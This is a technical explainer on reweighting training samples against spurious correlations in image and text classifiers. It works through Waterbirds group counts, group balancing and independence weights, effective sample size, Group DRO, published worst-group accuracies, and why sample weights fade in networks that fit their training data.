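# Reweighting training samples against spurious correlations, and knowing which biases a model has learned

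## Bias cues, off-diagonal samples and the aim of reweighting

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. People usually build one by collecting pictures, labelling each with the right class, and running a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The procedure doesn't specify which part of the picture the classifier should use. If ducks nearly always appear on water in the collection, a classifier can do well on ducks by recognising water, and then fail on a duck in a car park. Machine learning researchers call the link between water and the label "duck" a spurious correlation. One family of remedies, called reweighting, gives more weight in training to the unusual pictures, which show ducks without water or water without ducks.

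The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a cue as any factor that varies in the data, such as colour, shape or size. The task cue, here the bird, is the one people want the model to use. A bias cue, here the water, also predicts the label in the training data, but people do not want the model to use it.

### The label-by-cue table

The standard example is an artificial dataset named Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a new background, either land (forest) or water (ocean or lake). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind got the background that suits them and 5% got the other one. *ExMap* (2024) gives the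 counts, which add up to 4,795 pictures:

| Label | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In 4,555 of these pictures, the background agrees with the label. They lie on the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right, so they are called on-diagonal samples (many papers say "bias-aligned"). The other 240, landbirds over water and waterbirds in the forest, are off-diagonal samples, also known as atypical or "bias-conflicting" samples. Each cell of the table is a group, meaning all samples that share one combination of label and bias cue. The smallest group, waterbirds in the forest, has 56 pictures, because waterbirds are the scarcer class and only 5% of them are in the forest.

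### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training set:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the i-th picture and its label, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. Every picture counts equally, which sounds fair but has an awkward consequence. Sort the sum by group, and each group's average loss $\bar\ell_g$ counts in proportion to the group's size $n_g$:

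$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bar\ell_g$$

In Waterbirds, 73% of the training pictures show landbirds on land and 1.2% show waterbirds on land. A rule that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background is right on 95% of the training pictures but wrong on every off-diagonal one. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

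Real networks fall somewhere in between. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (a ResNet-50) on Waterbirds by ERM, its accuracy on new pictures was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. They also trained one on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the bias cue, and its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Training accuracy did not reveal the gap in either case, because both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly in every group.

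It may seem odd that a network uses the background at all when the bird is there in every picture. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works through a simplified model that makes the reason plain. Suppose the task cue points to the right label with probability p and the bias cue with probability ρ, and suppose the two err independently of each other. Logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) with unlimited data then credits each cue with evidence equal to its log-odds:

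$$s_{\text{task}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad s_{\text{bias}} = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

When the cues disagree, the classifier follows the one with the larger log-odds. A background that fits the label 95% of the time has log-odds of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If the bird's features identify it correctly only 90% of the time, their log-odds are about 2.2, and the classifier follows the background on every off-diagonal picture. This is the right choice on average, because as long as p is below 1, the background carries information about the label, and a model that ignores it loses some accuracy on data that resemble the training set.

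Alavi also treats the case where the task cue and the bias cue both fit every training label. Training by gradient descent (small repeated steps that lower the loss) then ends up giving weight to both cues, in proportion to how strongly each shows up in the input. If the birds are faint and the lakes behind them are vivid, the model relies more on the lakes.

Some cues are also easier to learn than others. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of neural network on drawings of simple shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all matched the label perfectly, so no cue was more informative than another. They then tested the networks on drawings where the cues disagreed. For example, a small blue triangle might have the scale of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the class the network predicts shows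 which cue it uses. All three kinds of network relied on colour far more than on any other cue, and this held across ten random starting points. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to rely on ethnicity more than on gender or age.

Scimeca and colleagues explain this by simplicity. A cue with a short description corresponds to many more settings of a network's parameters than a complicated one does, so training is more likely to end in one of those settings. *Learning from Failure* (2020) similarly states that the easier a bias cue is, the more likely a classifier is to suffer from it. But according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models sometimes adopt a bias cue that is no easier to learn than the task cue, and they tend to do so when the task cue is the noisier of the two, as one would expect from Alavi's log-odds.

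Reweighting acts on the shares in the average. It multiplies each sample's loss by a chosen number $w_i$, larger for off-diagonal samples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Reweighting aims to give the 240 Waterbirds pictures whose background doesn't match the bird enough extra weight that the background stops predicting the label in the weighted data. A model that follows the background would then no longer get a low loss. There are several formulas for the weights, but a large neural network may not respond to them.

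### When every sample lies on the diagonal

The training set of Scimeca and colleagues had no off-diagonal samples. In a smaller version with three colours and three shapes, every red drawing might be a circle, every green one a square and every blue one a triangle. If one person labels the drawings by colour and another labels them by shape, the two labelled datasets are identical. A perfect colour classifier and a perfect shape classifier both score 100% on them, and nobody can tell from the data whether the labels were meant to record colour or shape. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a setting underspecified.

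The choice of cue matters as soon as colour and shape no longer coincide. On a test set that contains all nine combinations equally often, a pure colour classifier gets every colour right but only a third of the shapes. More training data of the same kind would not change this, and neither would reweighting, because a group with no samples adds nothing to the loss whatever its weight. Mucsányi and colleagues remark that conference papers often claim to solve this case, but that the methods usually rely on a hidden extra assumption.

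So developers need extra information. Mucsányi and colleagues sort the possible sources into a grid, by what the training set contains and by whether the developers have any samples from the conditions in which the model will work (test samples). In the headings below, a bias label is an annotation of the bias cue, such as "water background".

| | No off-diagonal training samples | Some, without bias labels | Some, with bias labels |
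|---|---|---|---|
| No test samples | Impossible | Detect the off-diagonal samples and give them more weight | Give the off-diagonal samples more weight |
| A few labelled test samples | Train several candidate models and select among them | Combine methods | Combine methods |

Bias labels make the problem much easier because anyone who has them can find the off-diagonal samples by selecting those whose label and bias label differ. Mucsányi and colleagues describe up-weighting these samples and running ERM as the most naive approach, though one that can perform well. In this setting, the off-diagonal samples may make up 1% of the training set or less. Without bias labels, someone first has to guess which samples are off-diagonal, and the result depends on that guess. The grid also has a row for unlabeled test samples, but Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that these are enough in general.

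### The usual test sets

Most experiments on reweighting use a handful of datasets, and they differ in how much control the researcher has over the bias cue.

- Waterbirds is small and fully controlled. Its validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure.
- The CelebA hair-colour task uses real portraits, 162,770 of them for training, and its smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
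- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits tinted so that colour usually gives the digit away, as *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) describes. The on-diagonal share is a dial that researchers can turn, and *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) uses the common settings of 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.5%.
- UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), asks whether a car is an urban or a country model and has two bias cues, the background and a second object placed in the scene. Each matches the class 95% of the time, according to *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024). Two classes and two binary cues make eight groups.
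- COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 categories of object, often several to a picture. Nobody planted a bias cue in it, and any object may serve as one for any other.

### Bias depends on the task

Whether a cue counts as a bias depends on what people want from the model. Mucsányi and colleagues write that tasks are "always defined by humans" and are not inherent to the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with the birds. Someone might want to classify the pictures by habitat, in which case the background is the relevant feature and the bird's plumage the spurious one. The same 240 pictures in Waterbirds would still be off-diagonal, but their labels would be different.

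Statistics computed from the pictures can therefore show that bird and background are correlated, but not whether the correlation is a bias, which is a judgment about the task. A correlation can be unwanted even when it isn't an accident of data collection. Waterbirds, for example, really do spend more time on water.

### Dataset correlation and learned bias

A further distinction concerns the model. A dataset correlation is a statistical association between a cue and the label in the training data, and it exists whether or not any model uses it. A learned bias is a bias cue that one particular trained model relies on. The way to establish a learned bias is to change the cue, leave the rest of the input alone, and see whether the output moves. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, turn this into a number. Let $z_c(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicts on picture x, and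 let $x^{\setminus q}$ be the same picture with cue q removed. Then

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

measures how much the prediction owes to the cue. A positive value means that the model relies on q for that picture. The predicted class need not change, because a cue can contribute a good deal to a decision without being enough to reverse it.

The two notions can differ widely, as a case from PASCAL VOC shows. This old benchmark is a set of photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) noticed that about a fifth of its horse pictures carry a photographer's source tag in the bottom margin, which had gone unnoticed when the benchmark was set up. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a summary of local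 image patterns to a linear classifier. The two were nearly level on horses, with average precision (a score for how well a model ranks the right pictures first) of 81.60% for the neural network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

Then Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model's evidence for "horse" dropped sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". So only the Fisher vector model had learned the tag as a bias, which could not be seen from the two models' scores on horses. Some of the difference may come from the training data rather than the type of model. The Fisher vector model was trained on the 2007 edition of the dataset and the network on the 2012 edition,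 though both were tested on the 2007 test set, and the network was also pretrained on other images.

The neural network had also learned a bias. Its developers had made every picture square by repeating the edge pixels to fill the borders, which for aeroplanes mostly produced strips of plain blue. The network used these strips to recognise aeroplanes, a cue that no table of labelled objects would contain. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed it when they checked the network by hand, but an automated analysis later revealed it.

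Sample weights computed from a table of counts depend only on the dataset, so counting source tags on horse pictures would give both models the same weights, even though only the Fisher vector model used the tag.

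## Computing the weights when the bias is known and labelled

When every training sample has a task label y and a bias label b, the weights are easy to compute from a table of counts. Waterbirds has both labels because its makers chose the backgrounds. In most real datasets, someone would have to add the bias labels, which is often expensive.

### From counts to weights

Weighting lets developers train on a dataset as if its groups had different proportions. If a group makes up a share p(g) of the training set and they want it to count for a share t(g), they give each of its samples the weight t(g)/p(g). The group's share of the total weight is then p(g) · t(g)/p(g) = t(g). Statisticians call this importance weighting. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, give the general result that, with these weights, the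 average training loss approaches the average loss under the target proportions as the dataset grows.

What remains is to choose the target. Group balancing gives all G groups the same share, 1/G. A group with $n_g$ of the N samples has the share $n_g/N$, so the weight is

$$w_g = \frac{1/G}{n_g/N} = \frac{N}{G\,n_g}$$

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the G. Omitting it scales every weight by the same factor, so the minimum doesn't move.

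Another target leaves each label and each background as common as before and removes only the link between them. Call this independence weighting:

$$w(y,b) = \frac{p(y)\,p(b)}{p(y,b)}$$

Two lines show that it works. Write $p_w$ for shares in the weighted data:

$$p_w(y,b) = w(y,b)\,p(y,b) = p(y)\,p(b)$$

$$p_w(y) = \sum_b p(y)\,p(b) = p(y), \qquad p_w(b) = \sum_y p(y)\,p(b) = p(b)$$

The joint share is the product of the separate shares, which is the definition of independence, and the separate shares haven't changed.

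For the 56 waterbirds on land, group balancing gives a weight of 4,795/(4 × 56), or 21.4. Independence weighting uses the row and column totals, 1,113 waterbirds and 3,554 land backgrounds, and gives (1,113 × 3,554)/(4,795 × 56), or 14.7. The table shows the weights for all four groups, with each group's weighted total (number of pictures times weight) in brackets.

| Group | Pictures | Group balancing | Independence weighting |
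|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 (1,199) | 0.78 (2,729) |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.51 (1,199) | 5.18 (953) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.41 (1,199) | 14.73 (825) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 (1,199) | 0.27 (288) |

(Readers who look these counts up may run into a slip. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list them as above, but Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, print them with both the birds and the backgrounds swapped, so that the 56 pictures appear as landbirds on water.)

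In the raw data, waterbirds appear in 1.6% of the images with land backgrounds and 85.2% of those with water backgrounds. Independence weighting changes both figures to 23.2%, the share of waterbirds in the whole dataset. Group balancing also removes the correlation between bird and background, but it raises the share of waterbirds to 50%. In Alavi's model, both formulas reduce the log-odds of the background from about 2.9 to zero.

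The choice between independence weighting and group balancing depends on where the model will be used. If landbirds are three times as common there, independence weighting preserves that ratio in the training data, and the model can use it when a picture is unclear. Group balancing suits worst-group accuracy better, since that metric counts the rarest group as much as the largest. Independence weighting also has an odd side effect on Waterbirds. Three quarters of the backgrounds are land, so it gives waterbirds on water a weight of only 0.27, and the total weight of waterbirds on land ends up nearly three times that of waterbirds on water.

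Mucsányi and colleagues mention a coarser division, with all on-diagonal samples in one group and all off-diagonal samples in another, which may be more stable when off-diagonal samples are very few. On Waterbirds, balancing these two groups gives weights of 0.53 and 10.0. In this dataset, it also breaks the link between bird and background, because the off-diagonal share is 5% in both classes.

For datasets with many classes, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, write group balancing in closed form. With C equally common classes, C values of the bias cue and an on-diagonal share ρ, the weights are

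$$w_{\text{on}} = \frac{1}{C\rho}, \qquad w_{\text{off}} = \frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}$$

Colored MNIST has ten digits. At ρ = 95%, an off-diagonal image gets a weight of 18 and an on-diagonal image gets about 0.11. At ρ = 99.5%, the off-diagonal weight is 180. If all colours are equally common, independence weighting gives the same weights.

### What large weights cost

A weight of 21 makes 56 pictures count like 1,199, but they're still only 56 pictures. If they happen to show an unusual number of gulls, or three of them have the wrong label, the weighting magnifies the accident. The effective sample size puts a number on this:

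$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the samples' losses are independent and each has variance σ², their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. This equals σ²/$n_{\text{eff}}$, so the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ samples.

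Under group balancing, the effective sample size simplifies to $G^2 / \sum_g (1/n_g)$, which is about 652 for Waterbirds' 4,795 pictures. The standard error is therefore 2.7 times what it would be with equal weights. The smallest group, with 56 pictures, contributes 73% of the sum. Adding 10,000 more landbirds on land would raise the effective sample size only from 652 to 658, whereas adding 56 more waterbirds on land would raise it to about 1,026. Less extreme weightings reduce the effective sample size less. It is about 1,190 with independence weighting and about 910 when balancing just the on-diagonal and off-diagonal samples. On Colored MNIST at 99.5%, group balancing gives an effective sample size of 0.6% of the dataset.

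Whether this noise is worth accepting is a question that Holstege and colleagues answer exactly for one simple case. They take linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship) with two groups whose outcomes differ by a constant gap a. One group makes up a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training data and will make up $p_{\text{te}}$ in use. If training gives it the share p, the error from noise is approximately

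$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{p^2}{p_{\text{tr}}} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p_{\text{tr}}}\right]\frac{d+1}{n}$$

where σ² is now the noise in the outcomes, n the number of samples and d the number of input features. The bracket divided by n is just 1/$n_{\text{eff}}$. This error is smallest at $p = p_{\text{tr}}$, with no reweighting at all. The error from having the wrong proportions is smallest at $p = p_{\text{te}}$. The best compromise lies in between:

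$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{te}} + \eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,a^2\,p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}$$

If a minority group makes up 10% of the training data but will make up 50% of the data in use, and there are 100 features and noise as large as the gap (σ² = a²), the best share of the training weight to give the minority is 29% with 1,000 samples and 46% with 10,000. The standard formula would give it 50% in both cases, which is right only in the limit of unlimited data and is too much for small datasets.

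These numbers are for linear regression and don't carry over directly to neural networks. But Holstege and colleagues also tried the idea on last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only its final linear layer. They tuned the group weights on held-out data instead of taking them from the formula. Worst-group accuracy generally improved, and improved more when the dataset or its minority groups were small.

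### Reweighting, resampling and discarding

A developer can also leave the loss alone and change how often each sample comes up, by picking one of the four groups with equal probability and then picking a picture from that group. Each waterbird on land then has a 1 in 224 chance of being the next picture, and each landbird on land has a 1 in 13,992 chance. In one epoch (4,795 draws, as many as there are training pictures), a given waterbird on land comes up 21.4 times on average, which equals its weight. Resampling and reweighting therefore push the model in the same direction on average.

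Reweighting and resampling differ in how much the size of the training steps varies. Reweighting uses a waterbird on land once per epoch and multiplies its gradient by 21, while resampling uses the picture 21 times with its ordinary gradient. If all unweighted gradients had the same length, the mean squared length of a one-picture step would be 7.3 times as large under reweighting as under resampling. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, found that resampling does better in regression, classification and a reinforcement learning task, although the two methods are statistically equivalent. Many results reported as "upweighting" come from resampling. Neither method adds information, because both reuse the same pictures.

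Subsampling, the bluntest option, keeps 56 random pictures from each group, 224 in all, and discards the other 4,571. Every remaining picture has the same weight, so the effective sample size is 224, about a third of what it is with reweighting. By this measure, subsampling should be the worst of the three methods.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that for neural networks large enough to fit every training picture, discarding majority samples improves worst-group accuracy much more than up-weighting the minority. One reason is that the effect of weights can fade over long training, whereas discarded pictures stay out of the training set. The noise calculation above assumes that the weights have their intended effect, which may not be true for such models.

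Idrissi and colleagues point out that resampling comes close to subsampling if training stops early. After one epoch on Waterbirds, a resampled model has trained on every waterbird on land many times but on only about 1,015 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Their best resampled model stopped after three epochs, so it would have trained on about 64% of those landbirds.

The choice of groups to balance matters when subsampling. Balancing only the classes in Waterbirds cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, and only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water remain. Idrissi and colleagues advise against subsampling by class because its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.4%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. Balancing the classes by resampling, which discards no data, reached 86.1%.

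### Group DRO

All these methods fix the proportions before training starts. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, lets them move. Sagawa and colleagues developed it for neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Instead of an average, it minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \bar\ell_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\,\bar\ell_g(\theta)$$

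As before, $\bar\ell_g$ is the average loss in group g. The $q_g$ are nonnegative group weights that sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the worst group. The right-hand side is useful because we can optimize it with gradient steps that update θ to lower the sum and q to raise it.

Training starts with equal group weights and repeats four steps:

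1. Pick a group g at random, with all groups equally likely, and draw a sample from it.
2. Compute the sample's loss ℓ and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the sample, multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.1, the value that Idrissi and colleagues used, and all four groups start at a weight of 0.25. A waterbird on land with a loss of 2 multiplies its group's weight by $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, and after step 3 the weight is 0.29. A landbird on land with a loss of 0.1 multiplies its group's weight by only 1.01. If each group is sampled ten times, and the losses stay at 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other three groups, waterbirds on land end up with 69% of the weight. In practice, the loss for waterbirds on land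 falls as the model gets better on them, and the weights of other groups catch up.

Group DRO updates the group weights gradually, which avoids the instability Sagawa and colleagues saw in an earlier, simpler algorithm that trained only on the worst group at each step. Group DRO adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

A fixed weight depends on how many samples a group has, while a Group DRO weight depends on how badly the model is doing on them, so a small but easy group gets a large fixed weight and a small Group DRO weight. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), some fixed weights lead to the same model as Group DRO, but finding them requires solving the Group DRO problem. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, these weights may not exist. In a counterexample with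 two data points, Group DRO finds a compromise where the worse of the two losses is 0.6. Every weighted average of the two loss curves is lowest at a setting that fits one point well and leaves the other with a loss of 1.0.

Group DRO sets its weights from each group's training loss, which can understate the model's error on new examples from small groups. One Waterbirds model was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on test pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 points for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before comparing them, where C is a constant to tune. This makes the weights depend on group size again, though less strongly than N/(G·$n_g$) does. With C = 2, the value that worked best in their Waterbirds experiment, the added term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The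 adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### How the methods compare

The original comparison by Sagawa and colleagues covers Waterbirds, CelebA and the language dataset MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The bias cue is the presence of words such as "no" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. The fixed weights are those of group balancing, which Sagawa and colleagues did by resampling.

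| | ERM | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights achieve most of the gain but lower average accuracy by about two points. The Waterbirds averages are calculated by weighting each group by its share of the training set, so they favour a model that uses the background. On MultiNLI, fixed weights do worse than ordinary training.

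Idrissi and colleagues ran a larger comparison two years later. They tried 50 random settings of the training options for each method and ran each setting five times. They also added CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model sorts into toxic and non-toxic, with mentions of a demographic group as the bias cue. These are their worst-group accuracies:

| | ERM | Resampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
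|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Minutes per epoch | 39 | 33 | 5 | 39 |

Except on MultiNLI, the three methods that use bias labels perform too similarly to separate statistically. Subsampling is by far the fastest, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first. They suspect that Group DRO wins on MultiNLI because the bias there is mild: only about 16% of contradictions contain one of the negation words, so relying on that cue alone doesn't help a model much. Subsampling the six groups to the size of the smallest would still discard about 96% of the data, whereas Group DRO uses the losses to apply only as much correction as needed.

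On Waterbirds, ordinary training (ERM) scores 85.5% here and 63.7% in the earlier table, a larger difference than any between the methods within this table. Much of it probably comes from the more thorough search for training settings. That search also uses bias labels, because it picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (held-out data for choosing between models). When Idrissi and colleagues picked by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 17.2 for resampling, 10.4 for subsampling and 14.9 for Group DRO. They conclude that bias labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

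Recent comparisons give much the same ranking. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 73.2% for ERM, 89.9% for Group DRO and 92.9% for DFR. This method, whose full name is deep feature reweighting, refits only a trained network's final layer, using held-out data in which all groups are equally large. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy is 44.6% for ERM, 88.9% for Group DRO and 88.3% for DFR, while average accuracy is 95.5%, 93.9% and 91.3%, respectively. Hill and colleagues found that DFR consistently does better on CelebA when the groups are balanced by subsampling than by resampling or reweighting.

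DFR's lead on Waterbirds may be partly due to the dataset. Hill and colleagues count 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set, more than twice as many as in the training set, and DFR usually trains its last layer on validation data. Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning would be noisier without such an evenly split validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the harder case, in which data are scarce and the validation set is as skewed as the training set. The validation set then had too few minority samples for choosing models and settings reliably. The most consistent method in their tests, ahead of Group DRO and DFR, adds images to the training set that have been edited to break the spurious correlation.

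Small differences on Waterbirds may also reflect errors in its labels. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labelled as waterbirds in the dataset are landbirds. The error was large enough that Group DRO scored higher on a deliberately harder version of the test than on the original. In training, group balancing would multiply the weight of any such mislabelled image among the waterbirds on land by 21.

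Worst-group accuracy also doesn't show what a network's features encode. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, trained a network on CelebA with Group DRO and got a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. They then froze its features and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% for features from ordinary training, and a separate classifier could still predict the person's gender from the Group DRO features with 92.5% accuracy. Deng and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the original Group DRO model used gender. But its features still encoded gender, and a new final layer could use it.

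## When up-weighting changes what a neural network learns

Sample weights matter most when a model can't fit all its training data. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of fitting a simple line to points on a more complicated curve. The line has to miss some points, and the weights determine which ones. A large neural network can usually fit every point. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds and CelebA fit nearly all their training data, which left few errors for the weights to trade off against each other.

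When a loss can reach exactly zero, as squared error can, a model that fits every sample perfectly is optimal under any positive weights, because a weighted sum of zeros is still zero. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which only approaches zero. Weights lose their effect there too, but the argument is longer.

### Why the weights wear off

Take a linear classifier with score θ·x and labels y of +1 or −1. A sample's margin is $m_i(\theta) = y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$, which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. For large margins, cross-entropy behaves like the exponential loss, so weighted training amounts to minimising

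$$\sum_i w_i\, e^{-m_i(\theta)}$$

Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some θ gives every sample a positive margin. Doubling this θ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite θ is best, and gradient descent keeps making θ longer. The predicted classes depend only on its direction. Write θ = r·u, where r is the length and u the direction. Each term of the loss is then

$$w_i\, e^{-r\,m_i(u)} = \exp\!\left(-r\left[m_i(u) - \frac{\log w_i}{r}\right]\right)$$

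A weight therefore acts like a reduction of $(\log w_i)/r$ in the sample's margin, which shrinks to zero as r grows. When r is large, the samples with the smallest margins make up nearly all of the loss, so training turns u towards the direction that maximizes the smallest margin. This direction gives the maximum-margin classifier, which depends only on where the samples lie.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. A sample with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of it, and adding copies doesn't change which samples lie closest to the boundary. Discarding pictures can work when down-weighting them doesn't, because removing one near the boundary can move the maximum-margin boundary.

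A toy problem with two samples shows how fast the effect fades. Put a landbird at x = −1 and a waterbird at x = +1, use the score ax + b, and give the waterbird a weight of 21.4, the group-balancing weight for waterbirds on land. If training starts from a = b = 0 and takes very small steps, the two margins after time t are

$$a + b = \log(1 + 42.8\,t), \qquad a - b = \log(1 + 2t)$$

The boundary lies at −b/a. With equal weights it would stay at 0 throughout, which is also the maximum-margin boundary. With the larger weight, it starts out much closer to the landbird and drifts back:

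| Training time t | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the boundary | −0.55 | −0.22 | −0.13 | −0.10 |

More than half of the shift is gone by time 100, but the rest disappears very slowly.

Byrd and Lipton looked for the same effect in real networks. Soudry and colleagues had already proved that ordinary gradient descent takes linear classifiers to the maximum margin on separable data. Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network (a common design for images) to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each from the CIFAR-10 collection, and tried 17 weightings from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

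The differently weighted networks also tended to agree about individual pictures. On average, 82% of the weightings gave a test picture the same label, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The comparison is rough because the 82% figure uses majority votes over nine networks, which vary less than single networks. Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weighting fade in the same way in a residual network and in BERT, a language model they trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. All these experiments weighted whole classes, and none involved a known bias cue.

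Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied the proof for weighted training. For a linear classifier on separable data, and weights between 1/M and M (rescaled to sum to 1), they show that

$$\left\|\frac{\theta(t)}{\|\theta(t)\|} - \theta^*\right\| \lesssim \frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here θ* is the maximum-margin direction, γ* its margin and n the number of samples. The vector p* gives each sample's contribution to θ*, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights are from p*. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how quickly training approaches θ* but not θ* itself. Training is fastest when the samples near the boundary have the most weight.

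The same paper proves that the weights permanently affect the solution when the data aren't separable. The data in Alavi's log-odds model aren't separable, because the cues sometimes point to the wrong label and no classifier can fit every example. Group balancing can therefore permanently remove the background's log-odds in that model, though it may not do so in a network that memorises its training set.

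The log t in the denominator makes the approach to θ* extremely slow. Hill and colleagues retrained the last layers of networks on four standard datasets, and after ten times the usual number of steps the layers had still not reached the maximum-margin solution. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how much influence the weights have at the end of a normal training run.

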